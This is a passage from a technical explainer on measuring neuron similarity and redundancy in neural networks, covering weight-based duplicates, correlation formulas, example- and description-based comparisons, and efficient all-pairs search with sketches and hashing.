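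The signs also matter for interpreting a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap point out that the neuron that adds "John" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has its gate open only when its activation is negative. In practice, it therefore adds the reverse of its output vector. Comparing its output vector directly with those of other "John" neurons could wrongly suggest that it suppresses the name. Many gated neurons use both signs. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Some researchers therefore treat each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, or "pole" (explained in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai, 2026). To compare poles, we reverse the up and output vectors for the negative one.

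### Exact duplicates

Suppose two neurons in one layer have the same input weights **w**, the same bias $b$ and the same nonlinearity $f$, and let $\mathbf a_1$ and $\mathbf a_2$ be their output weights. Together they add

$$\mathbf a_1 f(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)+\mathbf a_2 f(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)=(\mathbf a_1+\mathbf a_2)\,f(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)$$

Both terms contain the same number $f(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)$, so we can factor it out and replace the pair, on every input, with one neuron whose output weights are $\mathbf a_1+\mathbf a_2$. This is why A and B merge into a neuron with output weights (0, 3) + (0, −2) = (0, 1). If the sum is zero, we can delete both.

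The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, in one simple kind of network, copies like these and a few other cases are the only sources of waste. The network has one hidden layer and uses tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. With a single input and output, it computes

$$F(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\tanh(b_i x+c_i)$$

In this notation, $a_i$ is the output weight of neuron $i$, $b_i$ its input weight and $c_i$ its bias. A network with fewer neurons can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, pairs each condition with a way to remove a neuron:

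| Condition | Why a neuron is unnecessary | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| $a_i=0$ | It adds nothing | Delete it |
| $b_i=0$ | It adds the same amount on every input | Delete it and add $a_i\tanh(c_i)$ to $d$ |
| $(b_i,c_i)=(b_j,c_j)$ | Two neurons always have equal activations | Merge them and add their output weights |
| $(b_i,c_i)=(-b_j,-c_j)$ | Two neurons always have opposite activations | Merge them and subtract one output weight from the other |

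For example, a network might have five neurons with $(a, b, c)$ equal to (2, 1, 0.5), (3, −1, −0.5), (1, 1, 0.5), (4, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The fourth has zero input weight, so it contributes a constant 4 tanh(1) = 3.05, which we move into $d$. The first three have the same input weight and bias up to sign. Merging them gives an output weight of 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so all three can be removed, leaving only the fifth neuron. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm reduces any such network to the smallest possible size with these steps. It takes little more time than sorting the neurons by their weights.

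Sussmann also showed that if two tanh networks of this kind have no unnecessary neurons and agree on every input, they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. A search by weights would then find a perfect match for every neuron. Duplicates can prevent these matches, because a neuron with output weight 1 can be replaced by two copies of it with output weights 5 and −4. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts first removes the unnecessary neurons, then makes all the input weights positive and sorts the neurons, so that networks that compute the same function end up with identical lists. However, separately trained networks almost never agree on every input, and networks that nearly agree can have very different weights.

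The first three conditions in the table make a neuron removable in a layer with any nonlinearity, but other architectures have further kinds of redundancy, which Farrugia-Roberts says nobody has catalogued. A ReLU layer can contain an unnecessary neuron even if no two of its neurons are duplicates. Since ReLU($z$) − ReLU(−$z$) = $z$, the following holds for any two numbers $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-p-q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-p)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-q)$$

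If a layer has neurons for all six terms, we can delete any one of them and adjust the output weights of the other five. A search that compares neurons two at a time cannot detect this redundancy.

Gated layers have a redundancy that a search by responses would miss as well. If two neurons have the same gate and the same output vector but different up vectors, adding the up vectors gives one neuron that does the work of both:

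$$\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x)(\mathbf u_1\cdot\mathbf x)+\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x)(\mathbf u_2\cdot\mathbf x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x)\big((\mathbf u_1+\mathbf u_2)\cdot\mathbf x\big)$$

The two neurons count as duplicates even if their activations are uncorrelated.

### Near duplicates

Two neurons are very unlikely to have exactly equal weights. If we drew a network's weights at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact duplicate would be zero. Training is not random and may favour redundant solutions, but in practice we still look for nearly equal weights.

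Farrugia-Roberts studies this by asking how small a tanh network could become if each weight and bias could change by at most $\varepsilon$ before neurons are removed. This mainly requires sorting the neurons into as few groups as possible, where all the neurons in a group can move to a common point. Consider four neurons with equal biases, sizeable output weights of the same sign, and input weights of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the first two can move to 1.05 and the last two to 1.25, so each pair can be merged, leaving two neurons. A simple method that adds a neuron to a group only if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the group's first member finds no groups here, because neighbouring neurons are 0.1 apart.

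Finding the best grouping is easy when each neuron has only one number. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether a network can shrink to a given size in this way is NP-complete when both the input weight and the bias can vary. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a logical formula into an arrangement of neurons, so that finding the best grouping would also show whether the formula can be true.

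Farrugia-Roberts stresses that this result concerns the worst case. Its proof relies on neurons placed precisely between competing groups, and trained networks may be much easier cases. Similar pairs are still easy to find, since we can check all $h(h-1)/2$ pairs of $h$ neurons, but choosing the best set of merges for the whole network may be intractable. The simple grouping method remains useful as a one-sided test. Finding a much smaller network nearby shows that the original is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a better grouping or a smaller network with quite different weights.

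### From weight angles to response correlations

In one idealised case, the angle between two neurons' input weights determines exactly how similar their responses are. Take two ReLU neurons with zero bias and input weights of length 1, at an angle θ. Let each entry of the input be an independent draw from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean product of their activations is then

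$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

This is half of the first-order arc-cosine kernel that Cho and Saul derived in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). They held two inputs fixed and averaged over neurons with random Gaussian weights. The activation depends only on the dot product of weights and input, so the same formula holds when we fix the weights of two neurons and average over random Gaussian inputs.

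To get the Pearson correlation, we also need each neuron's mean activation, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ or about 0.40, and its mean squared activation, 1/2. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean product and dividing by the variance gives

$$r=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta-1}{\pi-1}$$

At 60°, sin θ is 0.866 and (π − θ) cos θ is 2.094 × 0.5 = 1.047, so the mean product is 1.913/6.283 = 0.30 and the correlation is 0.913/2.142 = 0.43. At 180°, both terms in the numerator of the mean product are zero, so the correlation is −1/2.142 = −0.47.

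| Angle θ | Cosine of input weights | Mean product of activations | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.05 | −0.31 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | −0.47 |

The correlation falls steadily as the angle grows, so searching by weights and searching by responses would find the same nearest neighbour for every neuron. The two measures agree less well on neurons with opposite weights. These never fire together, but each ReLU neuron stays at zero on the half of the inputs where the other's activation varies, so their correlation is well above −1.

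Real inputs break the formula mainly because their entries vary by different amounts and are correlated with each other. Suppose one neuron has input weights proportional to (1, 1) and another has weights proportional to (1, −1). Their cosine is 0. But if the first entry of the input has a standard deviation of 10 and the second only 1, both neurons respond almost entirely to the first entry, and their activations have a correlation of 0.97. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) gives a more general version of the formula that handles this case. There, the cosine of θ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, which in this example is 99/101. If we know the covariance matrix Σ of the layer's inputs, we can correct the weight cosine accordingly:

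$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf w_1^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_2}{\sqrt{\mathbf w_1^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_1}\,\sqrt{\mathbf w_2^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\mathbf w_2}}$$

The comparison now needs probe inputs to estimate Σ, but it requires only one matrix per layer instead of a long response vector for each neuron.

The correction does not help with biases or inputs that are far from Gaussian. A strongly negative bias makes a neuron fire only when the input lies close to its preferred direction. Two such neurons with directions 60° apart rarely fire together, and their correlation is much lower than 0.43. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons without a close match in other networks usually have weighted sums that look Gaussian, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3 (kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur). Neurons with close matches tend to have large negative biases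 and very high skew and kurtosis. The formula is therefore least reliable for the neurons that are most interesting to match.

### Comparing weights between layers and between models

In many networks, weights from different layers can't be compared directly. In a plain feed-forward network, the fourth layer takes its inputs from the third and the third from the second, so the first input weight refers to something different in each. Transformer layers all share one running vector per token, called the residual stream, which lets us compute a cosine between neurons in any two layers. Each layer scales the stream's entries by different learned factors, so we should multiply input weights by these factors before comparing them.

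One can also compare the output weights of an early neuron with the input weights of a later one. A high cosine here means that the first neuron tends to activate the second, not that the two are alike.

All of this assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at different depths, which earlier studies had given reasons to doubt. Shone and Dunlap tested the assumption by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a vector has much the same effect when it enters the stream at a different layer, the two layers presumably use that direction in the same way. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". This is good support for comparing output weights between layers, but less direct support for comparing input weights, because the experiment moved only neurons'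 outputs. Since the result holds for most layers but not all, it makes sense to repeat the test on the layers being compared before relying on the cosine similarity between their neurons' weights.

Raw cosines between neurons in separately trained models are meaningless, because there is no reason to expect models trained from different random starting points to share coordinates. Suppose we rotate every vector in the toy network by 90° and adjust the weights to match. The network still computes the same thing, but neuron A's input weights change from (2, −1) to (1, 2), and the cosine between the old and new weights is 0. Cosines within the network stay the same, because all its vectors rotate together.

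A fitted rotation may get around this. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one language model's internal vector for "France", rotated and scaled it, and used it to replace another model's vector for "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The second model then answered "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, such transfers worked in a median of 41% of cases. Using the second model's own vector for "France" worked in 55%, so the rotation lost fairly little. More flexible mappings rarely did better. The same rotation could bring the weights of one model's neurons into another's coordinates, where comparing them by cosine would be meaningful again. But Cheng and colleagues tested factual recall, not neuron matching, and a rotation accurate enough to transfer a country's vector may be too imprecise to identify one neuron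 among thousands.

Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it continues training from an existing model's weights, so the neurons keep their positions and coordinates, at least at first. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons behind a newly trained behaviour, including a hidden one. They can do this from the weights alone, without knowing which inputs trigger the behaviour.

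## Scoring two neurons by their strongest examples or descriptions

Some methods summarise each neuron separately, usually from the inputs that activate it most, and then compare the summaries. A summary might be a graph of words, an average of image embeddings or an English sentence. Researchers can compare these summaries across layers and architectures without running both neurons on the same inputs, which comparing responses requires, or having shared coordinates, which comparing weights requires. However, anything a summary leaves out doesn't affect the score.

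### Graphs of triggering text

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) summarises every MLP neuron in a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, the method starts with the 20 training passages that activate it most. Each passage has 1,024 tokens, most of them irrelevant to why the neuron fires, so the method finds the token with the highest activation and keeps only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half that activation. It then replaces each remaining token with padding to see which ones matter. Finally, it uses a small language model to generate substitutes for the important tokens and keeps those that leave the neuron firing at least half as strongly.

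The result is a graph in which each path is a phrase that triggers the neuron. The path ends in an activating token, on which the neuron fires, and the tokens before it are the context required for it to fire. For example, the graph of one neuron in layer 4 contains the text "category: reptiles" and the token "idae", which ends scientific names such as Gekkonidae (geckos). Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

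Foote and colleagues then compared every pair of graphs. They counted two neurons as similar if their graphs shared more than 90% of their context tokens and more than 90% of their activating tokens. Of about 170 million pairs, 60 met both thresholds. One pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4, had identical graphs. Foote and colleagues suggest that such pairs may arise because superposition spreads a feature over several neurons, or because the model keeps spare copies of important features as a result of dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random.

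They describe the neurons in layers 1 and 4 as having identical behaviour, but identical graphs are not strong enough evidence for that. They tested the graphs by building each one from ten of a neuron's top passages and using it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. The average F1 score, which is 1 when a graph predicts every firing and raises no false alarms, was 0.68 in layer 0 but only 0.38 in layer 4. A typical layer-4 graph therefore gets much of its neuron's behaviour wrong even on the strongest passages, and two neurons that share such a graph could still differ a good deal. We also couldn't simply merge the two neurons, because layers 2 and 3 can use the layer-1 neuron's output but not the layer-4 neuron's.

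The overlap score also ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one neuron fires on the last word of "hot dog" and "cold water", while another fires on the last word of "hot water" and "cold dog". Their graphs have the same context and activating tokens, but the neurons never fire on the same phrase. Running the phrases from each graph through the other neuron would reveal the difference. The search probably makes the opposite error more often, missing related neurons because they fire on different tokens, such as "car" and "automobile". Foote and colleagues suggest replacing exact matches with token embeddings, vectors that lie close together for words with similar meanings.

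### Comparing examples by meaning

Embeddings can come from the network under study or from a separate model. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, takes them from the network itself. If $\mathbf x$ is the vector that a layer receives for a token, the neuron embedding is

$$\mathbf e=\mathbf w_{in}\odot\mathbf x$$

The symbol ⊙ means that we multiply each entry of $\mathbf x$ by the matching input weight, but don't add up the results. Adding them would give the neuron's weighted sum before the bias is added. The toy neuron A has input weights (2, −1) and bias −1, and the inputs (1.25, 0) and (0, −2.5) both give it an activation of 1.40. Their neuron embeddings are (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5), which have a cosine of 0, so we can tell that the neuron fires for a different reason on each input.

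Foote applied this to GPT2-small, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, the method collects up to 100 examples that activate it to at least 75% of its highest known activation, then groups them by the cosine distance between their embeddings. The median distance was 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 with $\mathbf x$ alone. Multiplying by the weights evidently removes information that doesn't affect the neuron's activation.

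To link different neurons, Foote takes the most central example of each group and searches for its nearest neighbours among the groups of other neurons. A polysemantic neuron can then have a different match for each of its behaviours. The distances above are between examples of the same neuron, so they are little evidence of how good these links are. Two neurons can have the same embedding even though they respond to opposite patterns. For example, a neuron with input weights (−2, 1) has the embedding (2.5, 0) on the input (−1.25, 0), and A has the same embedding on (1.25, 0). Embeddings from separately trained models, like the weights they come from, also have no shared coordinates.

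Foote avoids outside models because they might introduce structure that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* accepts this risk in order to compare neurons from any image network. Its method takes the images that activate a neuron most (30 are enough on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs) and crops them to the parts that matter. A separate model, such as CLIP, turns each crop into a vector. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so users can also search for neurons by typing a word. The average of the vectors, $\boldsymbol\vartheta_k$, represents neuron $k$, and the similarity of two neurons is the cosine

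$$I_{sim}(k,j)=\frac{\boldsymbol\vartheta_k\cdot\boldsymbol\vartheta_j}{\lVert\boldsymbol\vartheta_k\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol\vartheta_j\rVert}$$

The redundancy of a set of $m$ neurons is the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour:

$$I_{red}=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\ne k} I_{sim}(k,j)$$

If neurons A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0, then the nearest-neighbour similarities are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The redundancy is their average, 2.2/3 ≈ 0.73. Two models can be compared in a similar way, by averaging the similarity between each neuron in the first model and its best match in the second. The result depends on which model comes first. If one model detects only birds and another detects birds and cars, every neuron in the first has a good match in the second, but the car neurons in the second have no good match in the first.

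By this measure, larger and wider networks such as ResNet101 are more redundant. SemanticLens describes this as expected, since extra neurons leave room for copies. Part of the increase may be purely statistical, because the best match among many candidates tends to score higher than the best among few. The paper's dropout experiment avoids this problem by keeping the network's size the same. A VGG-13 image classifier became more redundant when trained with dropout, which gives some support to one of the explanations for the 60 pairs. However, dropout had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

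The developers also asked more than 218 online participants to judge the example images, and the computed scores correlated with these judgments at above 0.74. For similarity, the agreement depended on the embedding model, and newer versions of CLIP matched the judgments better. The scores therefore reflect what people see in the pictures fairly well, but the network may treat pictures that look alike to people very differently.

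### Similar meaning without similar function

Two neurons are semantically redundant if their strongest examples have similar meanings, and functionally redundant if the network can do without one of them. The detectors for zebra and boarfish stripes mentioned earlier may be only semantically redundant.

A search by meaning can also miss some of the neurons involved in a function. The SemanticLens study examined a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin but relied partly on irrelevant clues such as plasters, rulers and reddish skin. Of the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, the researchers found 40 that represented such clues and removed them. Adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma cases by more than 20%, so other neurons presumably carried the same information. Retraining the network on altered images worked much better.

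Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, let the network itself decide which examples are alike, by testing how each neuron responds to the other's strongest inputs. They split a dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that activates neuron $i$ most. Let $S_i$ be this set of images, and $S_j$ the corresponding set for neuron $j$. After scaling both neurons' activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they compute the averages

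$$\mathbf r_{ij}=\begin{pmatrix}\text{mean of } i \text{ on } S_i\\ \text{mean of } j \text{ on } S_i\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf r_{ji}=\begin{pmatrix}\text{mean of } i \text{ on } S_j\\ \text{mean of } j \text{ on } S_j\end{pmatrix}$$

The distance between the neurons depends on the angle between these two vectors:

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(\mathbf r_{ij},\mathbf r_{ji})}{2}}$$

Suppose neuron $i$ averages 5 on its own images and 3 on $j$'s, while neuron $j$ averages 5 on its own and 4 on $i$'s. The vectors are (5, 4) and (3, 5), with a cosine of 0.94 and a distance of 0.18. If neither neuron responded to the other's images, the vectors would be (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the distance would be 0.71.

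Bykov and colleagues use blocks because a neuron's single strongest image can be misleading. In the image classifier ResNet18, the output unit for Siberian huskies responds most to a picture of several dogs from the class "dogsled".

The same network's output units for zebras and lionfish were close, and the images that activated both had black and white stripes. The units for brooms and safes were also close, though their names don't suggest a connection. The images that activated both of them had watermarks. Because the score depends on a small set of images, a researcher can look at them to see what caused a match.

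Bykov and colleagues tested the distance by comparing it with distances between the class names in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, and with a measure based on word embeddings. Over eight ImageNet classifiers, the average correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.43 for a distance based on Pearson correlation. A variant that records the responses of the whole layer, instead of only the two neurons, reached 0.50. These gains are modest, and they had chosen the settings on one of the eight networks using the same word distances. It's also debatable whether a measure of function should agree with a dictionary, since the match between brooms and safes is wrong by WordNet's distances but reveals something real about the network.

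The method can also work without a dataset. Bykov and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the image until it strongly activates the neuron. This helps when a dataset lacks images of what the neuron responds to. Their example is a neuron in a version of CLIP that responds to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet images suggest a different interpretation. Distances based on generated images agreed somewhat less well with the word distances, at 0.35 for pairs and 0.40 for whole layers.

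### What the strongest examples leave out

Earlier we compared two neurons with responses (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Foote's cut-off of 75% would select only the first two inputs for both neurons, so the comparison would miss the second neuron's extra trigger. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their distance ignores inputs that activate a neuron moderately or reduce its activation. They consider it best suited to neurons whose output cannot be negative, such as ReLU neurons. For gated neurons, we would need a separate set of examples for each sign.

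A sample of examples can also miss triggers that are strong but rare. Foote found a neuron in GPT2-small whose main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1 among its strong examples. A random draw of 20 such examples would miss the second behaviour about 67% of the time, and a draw of 100 would miss it about 14% of the time. Foote therefore collects up to 100 examples and keeps the first ones above the cut-off instead of the strongest, which may all show the same behaviour. Tigges and colleagues report a similar case in a recent language model, where a neuron for Colorado has a rare "Tornado mode".

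Averaging can hide a neuron's behaviours even when the sample contains all of them. Suppose CLIP represents cats and cars by vectors of equal length at right angles. A neuron that responds equally to both has an average halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to both a pure cat neuron and a pure car neuron. SemanticLens checks for this by splitting each neuron's examples into two groups and measuring how far apart their meanings are. Foote's groups avoid the problem if we compare them one at a time. Averaging remains a limitation for DORA, although widely varying responses within a set of images can be a warning sign.

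### Searching by description

Written descriptions are the easiest summaries to search. Usually a language model reads the passages that activate a neuron or learned feature and writes a short description, and a text embedding is used to measure how similar two descriptions are. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used descriptions to compare separately trained sparse autoencoders and found that those trained on nearby layers of the residual stream were highly similar. Descriptions could also be similar because the language model repeats stock phrases, so a high score for nearby layers is better evidence of similar features if distant layers score lower.

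Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of language models, offers such searches to the public. Users can search more than 50 million learned features and other vectors by the meaning of their descriptions. They can also run a text through a model and list the features the text activates most, which doesn't rely on descriptions. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026.

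Individual pages also list similar units. The Neuronpedia page for a GPT2-small feature described as "terms related to the act of cleaning" has a panel of the features with the highest cosine similarity and a list of "correlated neurons". The top entry in that list has a Pearson correlation of only 0.11 with the feature and a cosine similarity of 0.02, so a listed unit isn't necessarily a close match. These "neurons" are probably entries of the residual stream, which the feature reads, rather than MLP neurons. On another feature's page, a listed unit has a correlation of +0.16 but a cosine similarity of −0.14. This can happen when a unit's average activation is negative, because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract the mean.

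Vague descriptions create false matches. If one neuron fires on drug doses and another on the names of bones, "medical text" describes both, and a search would pair them. Testing the description against random text wouldn't reveal the problem, since very little random text is medical. EleutherAI, a research group, proposes a harder test, where the description must distinguish a learned feature's examples from those of its nearest neighbours. It finds the neighbours by comparing the vectors that the features use to rebuild the network's activations. "Medical text" would fail this test if the neighbours were other medical features.

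Other researchers try to write better descriptions. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free prose, which they find is often vague and inconsistent, with a structured language. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's activations by meaning before describing them, then repeatedly revises each description based on how the neuron responds. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions in four ways, including simulating the neuron's activations. Neuronpedia users can do a simpler check by trying a feature on new text. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* calls this check crucial because the strongest examples can mislead.

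None of this helps when what a neuron adds to the output differs from what triggers it, as with the neuron that adds "John". Shone and Dunlap therefore have an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using a readout of what each one adds to the output, along with its top passages and description. Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A search for a detector only has to find one neuron that works, which is easier than showing that two neurons have the same function.

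## Searching all pairs in a large network

GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two such models means scoring 98,304², or about 9.7 billion, pairs. An exact search is feasible at this scale if it doesn't store the activations. Choosing matches from the scores is a separate step, and common rules for doing so can give quite different pairs from the same scores.

### Every correlation in one pass

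Running both models on 100 million tokens produces about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> activations, or 79 terabytes at four bytes each. (Gurnee and colleagues give a figure of 36 petabytes, which appears to be a slip.) They avoid storing the activations by writing the Pearson correlation in terms of running totals over the $n$ inputs:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i-n\bar a\bar b}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2-n\bar a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2-n\bar b^2}}$$

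We can update the totals after each batch of text and then discard the activations. In the earlier example, neurons A and C had responses (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Over the first four inputs, each neuron's activations sum to 7 and their squares sum to 25, and the products of the two neurons' activations also sum to 25. The last four inputs add 2 to C's sum and 4 to its sum of squares, and don't change the other totals. The numerator is then 25 − 7 × 9/8 = 17.125 and the value under each square root is 18.875, so the correlation is 0.91, as before.

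For whole models, the search goes through the layers in blocks:

1. Run both models on a batch of text.
2. Add each neuron's activations, and their squares, to that neuron's totals.
3. For each pair of layers, multiply the two tables of activations to get the products for every pair of neurons, and add these to the block's totals.
4. After the last batch, apply the formula to every pair.

GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, so there are 576 blocks. Step 3 is a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently. The table of products takes 39 GB at four bytes per pair. Each pair needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in total. A processor that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would finish in about five and a half hours. Running the two models takes about a twelfth as many operations as comparing their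 neurons.

A four-byte number holds about seven significant digits, so once a total reaches 16.8 million, adding 1 no longer changes it. Eight-byte totals solve this but double the table to 77 GB. Dravid and colleagues instead compute every neuron's mean and variance in a preliminary pass and standardise the activations before multiplying them. Gurnee and colleagues also skip padding, newlines and the beginning-of-text token, where enormous activations could otherwise inflate the correlations.

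### Fewer tokens and shorter lists

The number of operations is proportional to the number of tokens, so it falls to about 10<sup>17</sup> with the 5 million tokens that *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* uses. The table of products stays the same size. Using fewer tokens has a negligible effect on accuracy for most pairs, since the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, or 0.0004 for 5 million independent inputs. But the error can be larger in practice, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and a neuron that rarely fires has far fewer informative inputs.

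Keeping only the best few neighbours of each neuron saves memory. The largest models that Dravid and colleagues compare have about 2 million neurons, so a full table of correlations between two of them would take 16 terabytes. They instead compute the correlations one block at a time and merge each block's best candidates into a running list for each neuron. Storing ten neighbours per neuron takes about 8 MB for a model with 98,304 neurons. However, a block's correlations are final only after all the tokens have been processed, so we have to store the activations or recompute them for later blocks.

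A two-stage search combines both savings. We could score all pairs on 1 million tokens, keep the best 100 candidates for each neuron, and score only those on the full 100 million. This takes about 1% as many operations as the full search. It can still miss the partner of a neuron that hardly fires in the first million tokens.

### Estimating similarity from short sketches

A sketch is a short list of numbers that replaces a long response vector. Kutomanov's *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* uses a sketch called MinHash to estimate the Jaccard index. MinHash puts the inputs in a random order and records, for each neuron, the position of the first input that activates it.

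Neuron A is active on inputs 1 and 2, and C on inputs 1, 2 and 8. If input 8 comes before inputs 1 and 2 in the random order, the two neurons get different values. Otherwise they get the same one. Each of the three inputs is equally likely to come first, so the values agree with probability 2/3, which is exactly the Jaccard index. The computer scientist Andrei Broder proved in 1997 that this holds for any two sets. Repeating the procedure with $K$ random orders and counting how often the values agree gives an estimate of the Jaccard index $J$ with standard error

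$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{K}}$$

With $K$ = 128 and $J$ = 0.5, this is 0.044.

Kutomanov tested the method on the two 32-neuron networks described earlier. With $K$ = 512, the estimated distances for all 1,024 pairs differed from the exact ones by 0.014 on average. Matching neurons by estimated distance gave 28 of the 32 the same partner as matching by exact distance. The other four, none of which had a close match, swapped partners among themselves. Kutomanov reports average distances between matched neurons of 0.156 (exact) and 0.170 (estimated), but the individual pairs in the paper's tables average 0.183 and 0.180.

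The experiment is a fair test of accuracy but too small to test speed, because 1,024 exact comparisons take almost no time. For a layer of 2,048 neurons and 2 million inputs, Kutomanov counts about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations for exact comparison and calls this impractical, but the correlation search above is feasible with over 200,000 times as many. If each neuron is active on half the inputs, computing sketches of 512 values per neuron takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so MinHash reduces the work by less than a factor of ten. It saves more computation when there are many more neurons or when each is active on few inputs.

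Finding the nearest neighbour also requires more accuracy than estimating one distance. Kutomanov proves that 738 random orders are enough to rank two distances that differ by 0.1 correctly with 95% confidence. The same bound requires about 3,000 orders for 95% confidence that none of 98,304 candidates is ranked ahead of a true neighbour that is closer by 0.1.

We can also use sketches to estimate correlations. We subtract each response vector's mean and scale it to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their Pearson correlation (Khosla and Williams, 2023, *Soft Matching Distance*). We then give every input a random sign, +1 or −1, multiply each vector's entries by these signs and add them up. The product of two neurons' sums is a very noisy estimate of their correlation $r$, but averaging $K$ such products, each with fresh signs, reduces the standard error to at most $\sqrt{(1+r^2)/K}$.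 For $K$ = 1,024 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.035. Sketching both models takes about a fiftieth of the operations of the exact search, and comparing the sketches adds very little. With 98,304 candidates, sketching errors alone can make an uncorrelated neuron appear to have a neighbour with a correlation of about 0.13, so it's best to use the sketches to choose a shortlist and then compute those correlations exactly.

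### Skipping most of the pairs

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing most pairs at all, by sorting neurons into buckets where similar ones tend to meet. For example, we can divide 128 MinHash values into 16 groups of eight and compare two neurons only if they agree on all eight values in at least one group. The probability of this is

$$1-(1-J^8)^{16}$$

The probability of catching a pair is 95% for a Jaccard index of 0.8, 6% for 0.5 and 0.004% for 0.2. Smaller groups of MinHash values would catch more of the moderately similar pairs but also let through more dissimilar ones. Kutomanov's experiment uses MinHash only to shorten the vectors and still compares every pair.

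SimHash does the same for correlation by keeping only the sign of each random sum. Two neurons get the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle whose cosine is their correlation. This probability is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 50% for a correlation of zero.

Nearest-neighbour indexes are another option. One kind divides the vectors into groups and represents each group by its centre. With 98,304 vectors in 300 groups, we could compare a neuron with the 300 centres and then the members of the five closest groups, which takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons instead of 98,304. Searching with the negated vector as well finds strong negative correlations. *Find top correlations between features*, the documentation for an R function, describes a similar approach for Spearman correlation. The function replaces values with ranks, compresses the ranks by using principal component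 analysis to keep the directions of greatest variation, and then searches for nearest neighbours. In a neuron search, this compression could discard the few inputs that matter for a rarely active neuron.

All these shortcuts can miss true neighbours. We can measure how often by running an exact search for the nearest neighbours of 1,000 random neurons, which takes about 1% of the computation of the full search, and counting how many of those neighbours the fast method also finds. Exact search is usually feasible for a single pair of models, as Dravid and colleagues show. Approximate search is more useful for comparing many models or answering queries interactively.

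Before the search, Kutomanov removes neurons that are active on none or all of the inputs, since their patterns carry no information. Sorting the remaining patterns brings identical ones together without any pairwise comparison.

### From scores to matches

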